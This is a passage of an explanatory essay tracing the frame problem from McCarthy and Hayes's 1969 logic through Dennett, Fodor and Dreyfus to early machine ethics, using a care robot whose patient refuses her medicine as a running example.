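# The moral frame problem: how machine ethicists turned a problem in logic into one of moral recognition

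## The moral question and the frame problem of 1969

The moral frame problem is the difficulty of getting a machine to recognise when a situation is morally significant and which of its features matter morally. It is a problem in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. The name comes from the frame problem, a difficulty in logic that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The ethicist Wendell Wallach later applied the idea to morality and wrote of "framing problems".

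Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take her heart medicine, and she refuses. The robot could drop the matter, come back in an hour, argue with her or tell her doctor. Before asking which ethical theory should settle the choice, we have to ask how the robot recognizes that her refusal matters and that the television in the corner does not. She may be exercising her right to decide about her own body. She may be confused, or yesterday's pill may have made her sick, or a missed dose may be harmless today and dangerous tomorrow. Someone or something has to pick out the relevant facts from everything else in the room before any theory can be applied to them.

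An ethical theory is a general account of what makes actions right. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that brings about the most well-being, counting everybody. Kant held that we must act only on principles we could will everyone to follow, and never treat a person merely as a means. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, replaced the single principle with several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, which a person has to weigh against each other case by case. Applying any of these theories requires facts about the situation, but none of them includes a method for finding those facts. A programmer who chose utilitarianism for the care robot would need to know how much harm a missed dose does and how much distress the nagging causes. A Kantian would need to know whether the patient understands what she is refusing. A follower of Ross would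 need both kinds of fact, and would also need to know whether anyone had promised the patient's daughter that her mother would take the pills.

Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen use the term artificial moral agent, or AMA, for the kind of machine that machine ethicists want to build. An AMA's work can be divided into recognition and ethical reasoning. Recognition turns raw perception and background knowledge into a description of the situation that states its morally relevant features, the facts that count for or against an action. The ethical reasoner takes that description and returns a verdict on which actions are permissible. The patient's refusal of a drug is a morally relevant feature, but the fact that she refused at 8:04 probably isn't, unless the drug has to be given before breakfast.

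Designers can work top-down, from a theory or rules, or bottom-up, by letting a machine learn or evolve its moral responses, for instance from records of what experienced nurses did when patients said no. The choice affects how the machine recognizes moral situations as well as how it reasons about them. A rule such as "respect an informed refusal unless serious harm threatens" is useless to a robot that cannot tell an informed refusal from a muddled one, and a learning machine can draw only on what its records contain.

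### Situations, fluents and a telephone call

The word "frame" entered this discussion from work that had no ethical purpose. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a certain strategy will achieve its goal. They split intelligence into an epistemological part, which is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows, and a heuristic part, which is the mechanism that finds the solution. Their paper deals only with the first. To keep the two apart, they imagined a machine called the Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me" and which looks for no proofs of its own. A human experimenter gives it the steps of a proof, and it checks them and acts once the proof establishes that it ought to. The frame problem arises even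 for this machine because the facts that a sensible person writes down do not entail the conclusion, so the source of the problem cannot be slow or clumsy search.

Their formal language is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a user of the calculus states some facts about it and deduces others. A fluent is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, which in the simplest case is true or false. For example, whether it is raining at a place *x* is a fluent that is true in some situations and false in others. Actions lead from one situation to the next. The expression *result(p, a, s)* stands for the situation that comes about when person *p* carries out action *a* in situation *s*.

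An effect axiom states what an action brings about. One of McCarthy and Hayes's examples concerns a safe: if a person is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key. Another describes dialling a telephone, and it is the one that led them into trouble. In symbols, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if ... then":

*at(q, home(q), s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ telephone(x) → in-conversation(p, q, result(p, dial(phone-number(q)), s))*

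In words, if *q* is at home and *p* has a telephone *x*, then after *p* dials *q*'s number the two are in conversation.

Person *p* plans to look up *q*'s number in the telephone book and then dial it. McCarthy and Hayes gave seven premises for this plan. The first two are that *p* has a telephone book and that *q* is listed in it. The third is that anyone who has the book and looks up a listed person then knows that person's number. The fourth is the dialling axiom, and the last three are that *q* is at home, that a certain object is a telephone, and that *p* has it. These premises seem to cover everything, and any reader would agree that the call goes through.

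It cannot be proved. Call the starting situation *s₀* and the one after the lookup *s₁*. By the third premise, *p* knows the number in *s₁*. The dialling axiom then requires that *q* is at home and *p* has a telephone in *s₁*, but the premises establish these facts only for *s₀*. They leave open the possibility that looking up a number makes *p*'s telephone disappear or causes *q* to leave home.

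To repair the proof, McCarthy and Hayes rewrote the premise about looking up numbers so that it also guaranteed that *q* stays put and *p* keeps the telephone. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". Logicians now call a separate statement of this kind a frame axiom. The one for *q*'s whereabouts would be:

*at(q, y, s) → at(q, y, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s))*

In words, this means that if *q* is at place *y*, then *q* is still at *y* after *p* has looked up *q*'s number. The statement is true and trivial, but a program of this type needs one like it for every action and every fact that the action leaves unchanged.

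McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem after a remedy they had in mind. A designer would attach a number of fluents to a "frame" and describe each action by listing the fluents it changes, with the understanding that everything else on the frame stays the same. They compared this to assignment in the programming language ALGOL, where giving one variable a new value leaves the others unchanged. In a later draft, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy traced the word to the co-ordinate frames of geometry and conceded that "persistence problem", which some of his colleagues preferred, might have been the better name.

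### Counting the axioms

McCarthy and Hayes warned that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write down *n × m* conditions, one for each pair of an action and a fluent. The number is a little lower because some pairs are real changes, which belong to the effect axioms. Murray Shanahan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, therefore puts it at "almost" the full product, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. His smallest example has two actions, painting an object and moving it, and two fluents, its colour and its position. Two of the four pairs are effects, and the other two need frame axioms stating that painting an object does not move it and that moving it does not change its colour. Without these axioms, one cannot deduce that an object painted blue and then carried into the garden is still blue.

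For a slightly larger count, suppose the care robot has four actions: speaking a reminder, bringing a glass of water, opening motorised curtains by remote control, and paging the nurse. Suppose there are also six fluents: the position of the robot, the position of the glass, whether the curtains are open, whether the nurse has a page waiting, whether the patient has taken the dose, and whether she is in bed. That makes 24 pairs of actions and fluents. Bringing water changes two fluents, opening the curtains changes one, paging the nurse changes one, and the reminder itself changes none. So four pairs need effect axioms and the other 20 need frame axioms. Adding a seventh fluent that no action changes, such as the outdoor temperature, requires four more frame axioms, even though it has nothing to do with the robot's work. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents there are 100,000 pairs, and if each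 action changes three fluents, 99,700 of those pairs involve no change.

Writing out the axioms is tedious but feasible for a toy world, and McCarthy granted that it can be done when there are few actions and properties. He worried about a general database of common-sense knowledge, which would have many of both. He also argued that there ought to be a way to do without masses of facts about what stays the same, because people are not conscious of them and don't recite them when telling someone how to do something. This shows that some more economical arrangement exists, but not that it has the form of a logic.

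Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that frame axioms depend on context. In a world of toy blocks, it is normally true that lifting block B off block A leaves the top of block C clear. But if a contraption drops another block onto C when B is lifted, the axiom is false. A designer who has written out 99,700 axioms may therefore have to correct some of them whenever the world acquires a new mechanism.

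### Two neighbouring problems

Two other difficulties arise from the same formalism, and writers outside logic often confuse them with the frame problem. The telephone call example shows how they differ.

The qualification problem is the problem of listing all the preconditions an action needs. Under the dialling axiom, dialling leads to a conversation if *q* is at home and *p* has a telephone. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways in which the plan could still fail. For example, someone may have torn out the page with *q*'s number or inked the number over, *p* may be blind, the telephone system may be out of order, or *q* may suddenly fall ill. A designer can add a clause against each of these, but they observed that one can keep thinking up more mishaps indefinitely. Richmond Thomason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, dates the qualification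 problem to a 1986 paper by McCarthy, with the example of a car that should start when the driver turns the key, but the difficulty had already appeared in 1969 without the name.

The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects. If *p* reaches *q* by phone, *q*'s line is busy for everybody else, though no axiom about dialling mentions other callers. Thomason takes an example from the literature in which a suitcase has two locks and is open exactly when both locks are open. If the left lock is already open, opening the right one also opens the suitcase, as an indirect effect. Such effects complicate solutions to the frame problem that assume things stay as they are, because the designer must prevent that assumption from implying that the suitcase is still shut.

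McCarthy and Hayes proposed handling the qualification problem with an operator, *normally*, and this sketch turned out to matter for the frame problem too. Given the statement that a person who dials someone at home is *normally* in conversation afterwards, a program could conclude that this is *probably* so unless something in its database contradicted it, such as a statement that the telephone system is broken. McCarthy and Hayes thought the same treatment might work for many of the cases that had led them to frames, but they warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

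### Logics that can take a conclusion back

Researchers spent the next two decades on that idea. They wanted a general rule that a fact stays the same unless there is reason to think that an action changes it. Shanahan calls this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't accommodate such a rule because it is monotonic, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A rule with an open-ended list of exceptions has to let new information remove conclusions. For example, we want to conclude that moving a chair doesn't change its colour, but withdraw that conclusion if we learn that somebody moved the chair into a vat of paint.

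A logic is nonmonotonic if new premises can cancel old conclusions. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, illustrate this kind of reasoning with a student who meets his advisor on typical Thursdays. He assumes, but cannot deduce, that next Thursday is typical, because most Thursdays are and he has no information that this one isn't. If he hears that the advisor will be away, he drops the assumption.

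McCarthy's version was circumscription. It adds to the axioms a predicate for abnormality and a single rule about persistence, which Hanks and McDermott write like this, with ¬ for "not":

*T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))*

*T(f, s)* means that fact *f* is true in situation *s*. *AB(f, e, s)* means that *f* is abnormal with respect to event *e* in *s*, meaning that the event makes the fact stop being true. Under the rule, a fact that is true and not abnormal with respect to the next event is still true afterwards. This one rule replaces the many frame axioms, provided one can show that most facts are not abnormal. Circumscription does this by considering only the minimal models. A model is a way the world could be that satisfies the axioms, and it is minimal if its set of abnormalities cannot shrink any further. A conclusion follows if it holds in every minimal model.

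Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, tested this on a very simple story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. Their first three axioms state that the person is alive at the start, that loading the gun makes it loaded, and that a shot from a loaded gun leaves him dead and is abnormal with respect to his being alive. The fourth and last axiom is the persistence rule. No axiom describes any effect of waiting. It should follow that the person is dead, but it doesn't, because the axioms have two minimal models.

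| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | being alive, at the shot | being loaded, during the wait |

In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, which breaks the persistence rule once. The axiom about shooting then does not apply, because the gun is unloaded when it is fired, and the man's survival is normal. Each model contains one abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities includes the other, so circumscription cannot discard either model. It supports only conclusions that hold in both, and the man is dead in one and alive in the other, so it does not settle whether he dies. A person who reasons forward in time, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal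 happens, reaches the intended story. Circumscription misses it because it minimises abnormality over the whole story and gives no priority to earlier steps.

The result, now known as the Yale shooting problem, was damaging because it was so general. Hanks and McDermott argued that the failure did not depend on circumscription or on their way of representing time. It also occurred in default logic, a system by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in which one adds a rule of inference that if a fact holds before an action, and it is consistent to suppose that it still holds afterward, one may conclude that it does. The same failure occurred in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to develop.

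Repairs followed quickly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI describes several. The most intuitive minimises uncaused change instead of abnormality in general. This rules out the unwanted story, because the man's death has a cause and the gun's unloading has none. However, the logician then needs a formal theory of causation.

### Reiter's axioms

Another line of work returned to classical logic. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, Lenhart Schubert used what he called explanation closure axioms. Each axiom lists the actions that could account for a given type of change. Suppose a robot can stop holding an object only by putting it down. If it is holding object B and does anything other than put B down, it still holds B. This follows by ordinary deduction, without default assumptions or conclusions that might later have to be retracted.

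Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned this into a systematic method, and Schubert welcomed it as an elegant extension of his own. Reiter's successor state axioms take one fluent at a time and state exactly when it is true after an action: either the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For having an object, in a world where people acquire things only by picking them up and lose them only by putting them down, the axiom is as follows, where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if":

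*has(p, x, result(p, a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(x) ∨ (has(p, x, s) ∧ a ≠ putdown(x))*

This fixes the telephone proof. Let *a* be the action of looking up *q*'s number. Looking up a number is not picking up the telephone, so the first alternative fails. The second holds because *p* has the telephone in *s₀* and looking up a number is not putting it down. Therefore *p* has the telephone in *s₁*. The same axiom covers dialling, sneezing and any other action added to the program later. A second axiom of the same form, for people's locations, proves that *q* is still at home.

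The designer needs only one such axiom for each fluent, plus one for each action to state when the action is possible. For the care robot, six axioms about fluents and four about actions replace the 24 pairs. In the larger example, 1,100 axioms replace about 100,000, although the axiom for a fluent grows longer with the number of actions that can affect it. This method also meets the standard that Brachman and Levesque (2005) set in their teaching material on knowledge representation. They define a solution as a systematic procedure that generates all the frame axioms from the effect axioms, preferably in compact form, so that the person building the database writes down only effects and cannot forget a non-effect.

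The argument depends on the "only if" half of the double arrow, which asserts that possession changes only through picking up and putting down. If objects can also be stolen, the axiom is false and the program will prove false conclusions. In his subtitle, Reiter called the method "a simple solution (sometimes)". In its basic form, it needs a complete list of the actions that alter each fluent, and it leaves out indirect effects, such as the suitcase opening when its locks are released.

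A computational difficulty also remains. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepts that successor state axioms solve the representational frame problem, which concerns how much a designer has to write down, but he distinguishes this from an inferential frame problem. A program with compact axioms may still have to carry every fact it needs through every step of a plan, one deduction at a time. With 1,000 facts and ten steps, that is up to 10,000 small proofs that a fact has not changed. Thielscher offers a different calculus to avoid this. McCarthy's 1987 draft ends with a reminder to answer the same objection, McDermott's claim that the frame problem makes logic require a lot of computation. As a hint of his answer, McCarthy notes that solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle does not change the colours of the disks. Presumably he hoped to prove that once for the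 whole solution rather than for each move.

Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved" and that people who work strictly within logic no longer regard it as a serious obstacle. Gryz is less satisfied. He cites Leora Morgenstern's 1996 judgment that every proposed solution had failed in at least one respect, and he argues that simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain outcomes and continuous change make any full treatment difficult. The two views are closer than they sound, because Morgenstern was judging the proposals by the standard of common-sense reasoning in general, and her survey is older than much of the work on which Shanahan relies. The complaint of 1969 was only that nobody should have to write down *n × m* statements about what stays the same. Logicians have answered it for domains whose designer can list the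 fluents and say what changes each of them.

### No morality in the original

None of this involves ethics. McCarthy and Hayes discuss free will, but as a question about how a deterministic program could truthfully represent itself as having alternatives. In their literature survey, they give a few lines to the logic of obligation and permission, which they thought was only beginning to be useful for reasoning about action. They don't discuss the frame problem in either passage, and the paper's examples involve safes, telephones and a monkey that wants bananas.

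The logical work takes for granted that someone has chosen the fluents, a choice that matters a great deal for the care robot. Thomason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual practice: the person formalising a domain picks a fairly small set of features that seem important, much as a statistician picks variables, and he knows of no systematic account of how to do it. None of the six fluents given to the care robot above records a refusal. With Reiter's axioms the robot could prove, after speaking its reminder, that the curtains were still closed and the dose still untaken, but it could not represent that the patient had said no. A programmer can easily add a fluent for refusal, but only if they already know that refusals matter. Even then, the program would treat her refusal as it treats the curtains, as one more fact to carry forward. Working out which of the many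 things one knows are relevant to the matter at hand is a wider difficulty, the relevance problem, which philosophers soon called the frame problem as well.

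## Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), introduced the relevance problem to readers outside AI with a story about three robots.

R1, the first model, has only to look after itself. Its designers arrange for it to learn that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 chooses an action called PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, *t*) and gets the battery out before the explosion. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knew this but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

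None of the robots is asked to defuse or move the bomb, though people who retell the story sometimes call them bomb-disposal robots. The designers of a bomb-disposal robot would have told it which object in the room to attend to, whereas R1 has to discover for itself that the bomb is relevant to its plan for the battery.

R1 cannot infer the side effects of its actions, which is the ramification problem illustrated by the suitcase with two locks. Dennett connects R1's mistake with a shortcut that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed in 1971 to avoid writing frame axioms. The shortcut is to assume that an action changes only what its definition lists as changing. If the definition of carrying a plate to the table mentions only the plate, a system using the shortcut will conclude that the turkey on the plate is still in the kitchen.

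The designers therefore build R1D1, the "robot-deducer", which works out the implications of a plan before acting on it. In much the same predicament, it thinks of the same action, pulling out the wagon, and proves that this will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes when the robot has just begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. R1 drew too few conclusions, so its designers told R1D1 to draw them all. But a plan has endless true and useless consequences, and R1D1 cannot tell which consequences to work out first.

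More accurate knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines a version of the robot that knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others. Because a robot could have all the right expectations and still fail to use the one it needs, Dennett denies that the problem is only Hume's problem of induction, which concerns what our evidence entitles us to expect.

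The third model, R2D1, tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its project. The designers find it sitting outside the room and shout at it to do something. It replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications and putting each one on a list of things to ignore. Then the bomb goes off. R2D1 cannot leave a fact unexamined. It must deduce each implication before tagging it, so it does all the work R1D1 did and also has to judge whether each implication is relevant.

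Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, making the same complaint about logic. Because classical logic is monotonic, a program given axioms about relevance can still derive all the unwanted theorems, and can now derive statements about their irrelevance too. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, adds that sorting takes too long even when it works, because seeing whether a fact is relevant means considering it and drawing consequences from it. If R2D1 stores 100,000 facts and needs a millisecond to judge each one, a single pass takes 100 seconds. But some facts matter only in combination, as the bomb's position does with the wagon's movement, and 100,000 facts form about five billion pairs, which would take 58 days to judge at the same rate.

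Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen part of it, selected without going through everything. He did not have such a design.

### A sandwich at midnight

Dennett's robots are cartoons, and his argument that the problem is deep depends more on an example of a person doing something ordinary. He wants a midnight snack. He suspects there is sliced turkey, mayonnaise and beer in the fridge and bread in the breadbox, so he makes a simple plan and carries it out. To do this he has to know that friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread while he walks to his chair, that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with the hand that is holding the jar. We know trillions of such things, he says, including that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. Nobody could store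 them as one long list of sentences. They also can't all be derived from a few axioms, because experience keeps teaching us things that do not follow from what we knew before.

Dennett doesn't consciously think about any of this as he makes the sandwich. He argues that he uses the knowledge anyway, since he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile for spreading. He infers that some process in him must examine or test for this information quickly and unconsciously, without running hundreds of tests one after another. This inference is the step in his argument most open to challenge, because it assumes that being sensitive to a fact requires some kind of check on it. Dennett defends it by saying that the alternative would be luck or magic. His modest target for a robot is that it should be "surprised" to find the beer glass glued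 to the shelf, which requires it to have expected something else.

Dennett argues that philosophers missed the problem because they explained thought by the meanings of ideas and left out the machinery. His example is a child who stops raiding the cookie jar after several spankings. A follower of Hume would say that she refrains because the idea of reaching for a cookie now leads to the idea of pain. Reciting poetry would be an absurd response to the idea of pain, but something in her head still has to give that idea effects that suit its meaning, and Hume's account doesn't explain how this happens. Dennett compares the account to explaining how a magician saws a woman in half by pointing out that he only appears to do it.

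Minsky's "frames" and the AI researcher Roger Schank's "scripts" were already a popular proposal for ignoring things efficiently. They are stored outlines of typical situations (Minsky uses "frame" in a different sense from McCarthy and Hayes). A program that recognises the situation pays attention to certain features and assumes that the rest is normal. The outline thus solves in advance the relevance problems that its designer foresaw. Dennett grants that such programs often do well when situations match the outline. When they don't match, the programs cannot recover gracefully, and a designer has to add a provision for the case that went wrong. He likens the programs to the *Sphex* wasp, which keeps repeating its routine of checking its burrow until it collapses.

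The "cognitive wheels" of the paper's title are proposals about how thinking works that are "profoundly unbiological", however elegant they may be as technology. Wheels are very useful, but hardly any living things have them, apart from some bacteria and other microscopic creatures that propel themselves with rotating tails. Dennett suspected that every answer to the frame problem at the time was a cognitive wheel, including McCarthy's circumscription. Even if a robot running on circumscription eventually managed well in the real world, he thought, we might learn nothing from its inner workings about how people jump to sensible conclusions. He admitted that the concept was vague and mostly a rhetorical convenience. The objection also applies only to theories of the human mind, since an engineer who wants a care robot to notice a patient's distress does not need it to do so the way a nurse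 does.

### Fodor: anything may bear on anything

Dennett's problem is how to find the relevant facts in time. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher at MIT, thought no one could specify in advance which facts those were. His reason came from his theory of how minds are organised, which he summarised in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985).

Fodor divided the mind into modules and central processes. A module is like a special-purpose computer with its own private database, and in his view perception works this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, because our knowledge that they are equal doesn't reach the visual system. Fodor called such a system informationally encapsulated. Thinking depends on central processes, which can draw on anything we know when we decide what to believe.

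Fodor called this openness isotropy. In Chow's example, the result of tonight's football match is good evidence about whether there is beer in a friend's fridge if the friend's team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins. Background beliefs can make almost any fact relevant to any other, so no one can list the relevant facts beforehand. Fodor also said that thinking is "Quineian", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how firmly we accept one belief depends on all our beliefs taken together. He took both properties from science, where, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy".

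In 1987 Fodor described the frame problem as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot has to decide at some point that it has considered enough, and it can never be sure that it hasn't left out something important. Searching faster does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of looking for them. What counts as relevant also changes with the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

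Fodor also attacked the common sense law of inertia, on which the logicians had relied. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, since none of them is still a fridgeon. Whether most actions leave most things unchanged therefore depends on which properties we count. According to the encyclopedia entry, a logician can represent the effect on fridgeons quite compactly, so the example counts against the assumption that the formal solutions tell a designer which fluents to choose, not against the solutions themselves.

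### Dreyfus: relevance as a skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI long before Dennett's paper, thought that Fodor and the engineers both wrongly pictured a mind that holds a great store of facts and must pick out the relevant ones. He argued that if a mind has to recognise relevance by applying rules to stored facts, the process never starts.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes Dreyfus's example of a program that examines a picture. To identify two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out the shape and the hair as relevant and disregard the shadows. It can do that only in a broader context where it can expect to find faces, such as a home, and it must recognise that context by its own relevant features. Each context depends on a wider one, and Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". Wheeler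 explains that adding rules of thumb about relevance only moves the problem, because the program then has to determine which rules apply.

Dreyfus took his own account of relevance from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that we ordinarily meet things as equipment for doing something. A driver with a puncture sees a damaged part of her car and a spoiled journey, rather than a lump of rubber with a certain mass. The uses of things are connected without any obvious limit. Wheeler follows the links from his computer to his office and academic work, and also to computer games, then to arguments over how long his son may play them, and from there to being a good parent. Anyone who tried to write all this down as facts would never finish. Dreyfus held that people do not carry such a record around, and that a skilled person instead comes to a situation with "a readiness to deal with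 what normally shows up" in it. On this view, relevance is part of knowing how to do something, rather than another fact to look up.

Dreyfus rejects the step Dennett took in his kitchen example, from being sensitive to a fact to checking it. The regress is a strong argument against a program that must recognise every context by explicit rule. It is a weaker argument against machines in general, since it leaves open that a machine could also have the readiness, through training or some other route. Dreyfus's positive account is also thin. Wheeler, who shares much of his outlook, considers it incomplete until someone explains how a physical system could have such a readiness, and Dennett's remark about the magician also applies here.

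Wheeler also distinguishes acting fluently within one context from moving between an open-ended range of contexts. He thinks that special-purpose links between perception and action may be enough for the first, but that the second needs a different kind of mechanism, in which many components continuously influence one another. A care robot on its medication round has to do both, because a patient who is refusing a pill may turn out to be having a stroke.

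### Had the philosophers changed the subject?

McCarthy, one of the people who had named the frame problem, commented on an earlier version of Dennett's paper in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He agreed with most of it but wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved. For the general problem, he liked Drew McDermott's suggested name, "prediction problem".

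McCarthy's other main objection concerned Dennett's image of a "walking encyclopedia" that walks over a cliff because it cannot find what it knows about cliffs in time. He replied that an encyclopedia can't walk at all, since knowledge does nothing without a mechanism to reason from it. He conceded that nobody had built a general mechanism for this and that the difficulties were poorly understood. Existing programs worked because people had debugged the particular facts they contained. Adding more true facts could make a program that had drawn only true conclusions start to draw false ones. This was a considerable concession from a defender of logic, and it left him disagreeing with Dennett mainly about what to call the problem.

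When Fodor wrote that the frame problem was too important to leave to the hackers, Patrick Hayes retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, report the exchange and call Fodor's version the loosest and grandest of the reinterpretations. Hayes complained that philosophers had taken the name of one problem and given it to another. He did not deny that there was a wider problem, which, according to Dennett, he had called "the whole pudding".

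Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, explain how the shift happened by distinguishing two perspectives on the frame problem. From outside the machine, it is the designer's task. Hayes described it this way in 1973, as the search for adequate "laws of motion", rules for how the world changes from one situation to the next. Fodor and Dennett took the inside perspective, in which the machine itself has to revise its beliefs correctly and efficiently as it acts. Dietrich and Fields regard the two perspectives as complementary, because designers would have nothing to solve if machines did not have to keep their beliefs up to date.

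McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program has the frame problem of 1969, since the proof about the telephone fails without frame axioms. But it can't have R1D1's problem, because it only checks proofs, and a human experimenter chooses which steps to give it. A designer could also give R1D1 one of Reiter's axioms, stating that whatever is on the wagon moves when the wagon does. R1D1 could then prove in a line or two that the bomb will come out with the battery, but only if it thought to check what would happen to the bomb. So Hayes was right that there were two problems, and solving his does not solve the other.

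### Replies to Fodor

Dietrich and Fields also tried to show that Fodor had asked for something impossible. We usually only learn afterwards that a fact was relevant. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity, they thought it competed with Darwin's theory, and only later saw that it supported Darwin. A system that must never overlook relevant evidence would therefore have to consider every fact in the universe before accepting a single belief. If it leaves anything out to save time, it may leave out something relevant, and then by Fodor's definition it is a module.

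Updating beliefs raises a similar difficulty. You believe that it is dark inside your liver and that there are no horses on the moon, but you probably produced those beliefs just now rather than retrieving them from memory. To check all your beliefs against a new one, you would first have to generate them all, which would take longer than a lifetime. Dietrich and Fields conclude that no computer could be both isotropic and Quineian. They then argue from quantum mechanics that no physical system, including the human brain, could be either.

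The argument succeeds against a mind that never misses a relevant fact, but it is less clear that Fodor believed in such a mind. In a passage that Sperber and Wilson quote, he asks for "a nonarbitrary strategy for delimiting the evidence" to be searched, so he evidently expected a rational thinker to leave some evidence out. Dietrich and Fields count any fallible shortcut as arbitrary, although they admit in a note that shortcuts are not arbitrary in the ordinary sense of being capricious or unreasonable. On a milder reading, Fodor's question still stands, because people leave out nearly everything, usually leave out the right things, and nobody knows how. Dietrich and Fields sketch an answer. They propose that a machine facing a new problem should, at least some of the time, compare it almost indiscriminately with its other beliefs, guided only by slight similarities of form, instead of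 looking mainly at facts that seem relevant at first sight. It should still follow the obvious leads. This strategy, which they call promiscuous, would sometimes find the unexpected connection and often miss it, as they think people do.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson deny that people meet Fodor's standard of rationality or would want to. Suppose you are cooking for Granny and choose osso buco, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You forget that she once complained that good veal is impossible to find. Your choice was still reasonable, even though you knew about her complaint and it was relevant. Sperber and Wilson measure the relevance of a piece of information by its effect on our beliefs, weighed against the effort of processing it. Since nobody can compare all the possibilities, they suggest starting with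 whatever comes most easily to mind and continuing only while it yields something. Fridgeons pose no problem on this account, because nothing further follows from learning that a particle is one.

This explains how thinking can stop in time, but it does less to explain why what comes to mind is useful. Chow usefully separates these two questions. A robot that considered ten facts at random would always finish before the bomb went off, but it would nearly always lose the battery. Sperber and Wilson answer that evolution and learning have arranged human attention and memory so that useful things tend to come to mind together. Seeing a snake, for example, brings to mind what we know about snakes. That is plausible for people, but a new machine has neither evolved nor learned, so a designer or training has to supply the arrangement.

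### The debate around 1990

By the end of the 1980s the frame problem had its own meetings. Ford and Hayes (1991), in *Reasoning agents in a dynamic world*, collected work from a 1989 workshop in Pensacola, Florida. Researchers still did not agree on terms. Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, listed some of the names then in use, including the persistence, inertia, qualification, ramification, prediction, installation, holism and relevance problems, and remarked that the way they multiplied was itself like a frame problem. He proposed another, the symbol grounding problem, which is how a program's symbols can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. He doubted that adding sentences to a program would ever be enough, and thought its symbols had to be tied to a robot's own capacity to pick out and handle the things they stand for.

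Whatever people called it, the problem they argued about was now how an agent that knows a great deal selects the few facts that matter before it is too late to act, rather than McCarthy and Hayes's problem of how to economize on axioms. The care robot can face this problem too. It may have a record that yesterday's pill made the patient sick, much as R1 had a record of where the bomb was, and still urge her to take today's because it never connects the record with its plan. Her case is harder than R1's in one respect, because R1's goal of saving its battery is enough to make the bomb relevant, whereas her refusal is only an obstacle when measured solely against the care robot's goal of getting a pill swallowed.

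## How early moral machines were given the relevant facts

A care robot that judges everything by whether it helps get a pill swallowed needs some further standard, and the first machine ethicists looked for one in moral philosophy. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, asked which type of ethical theory could serve as the basis for automated ethical reasoning. He presented the paper at a Florida workshop whose proceedings Patrick Hayes helped to edit, but the paper does not mention the frame problem.

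### Which theory can a machine compute?

Gips thought that a robot that judges actions by their consequences would need ways to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict what each action would lead to, and evaluate the results. He acknowledged that prediction is extremely difficult, but he counted only the evaluation as the "ethical" component of the system, which in effect left describing the situation to the rest of AI.

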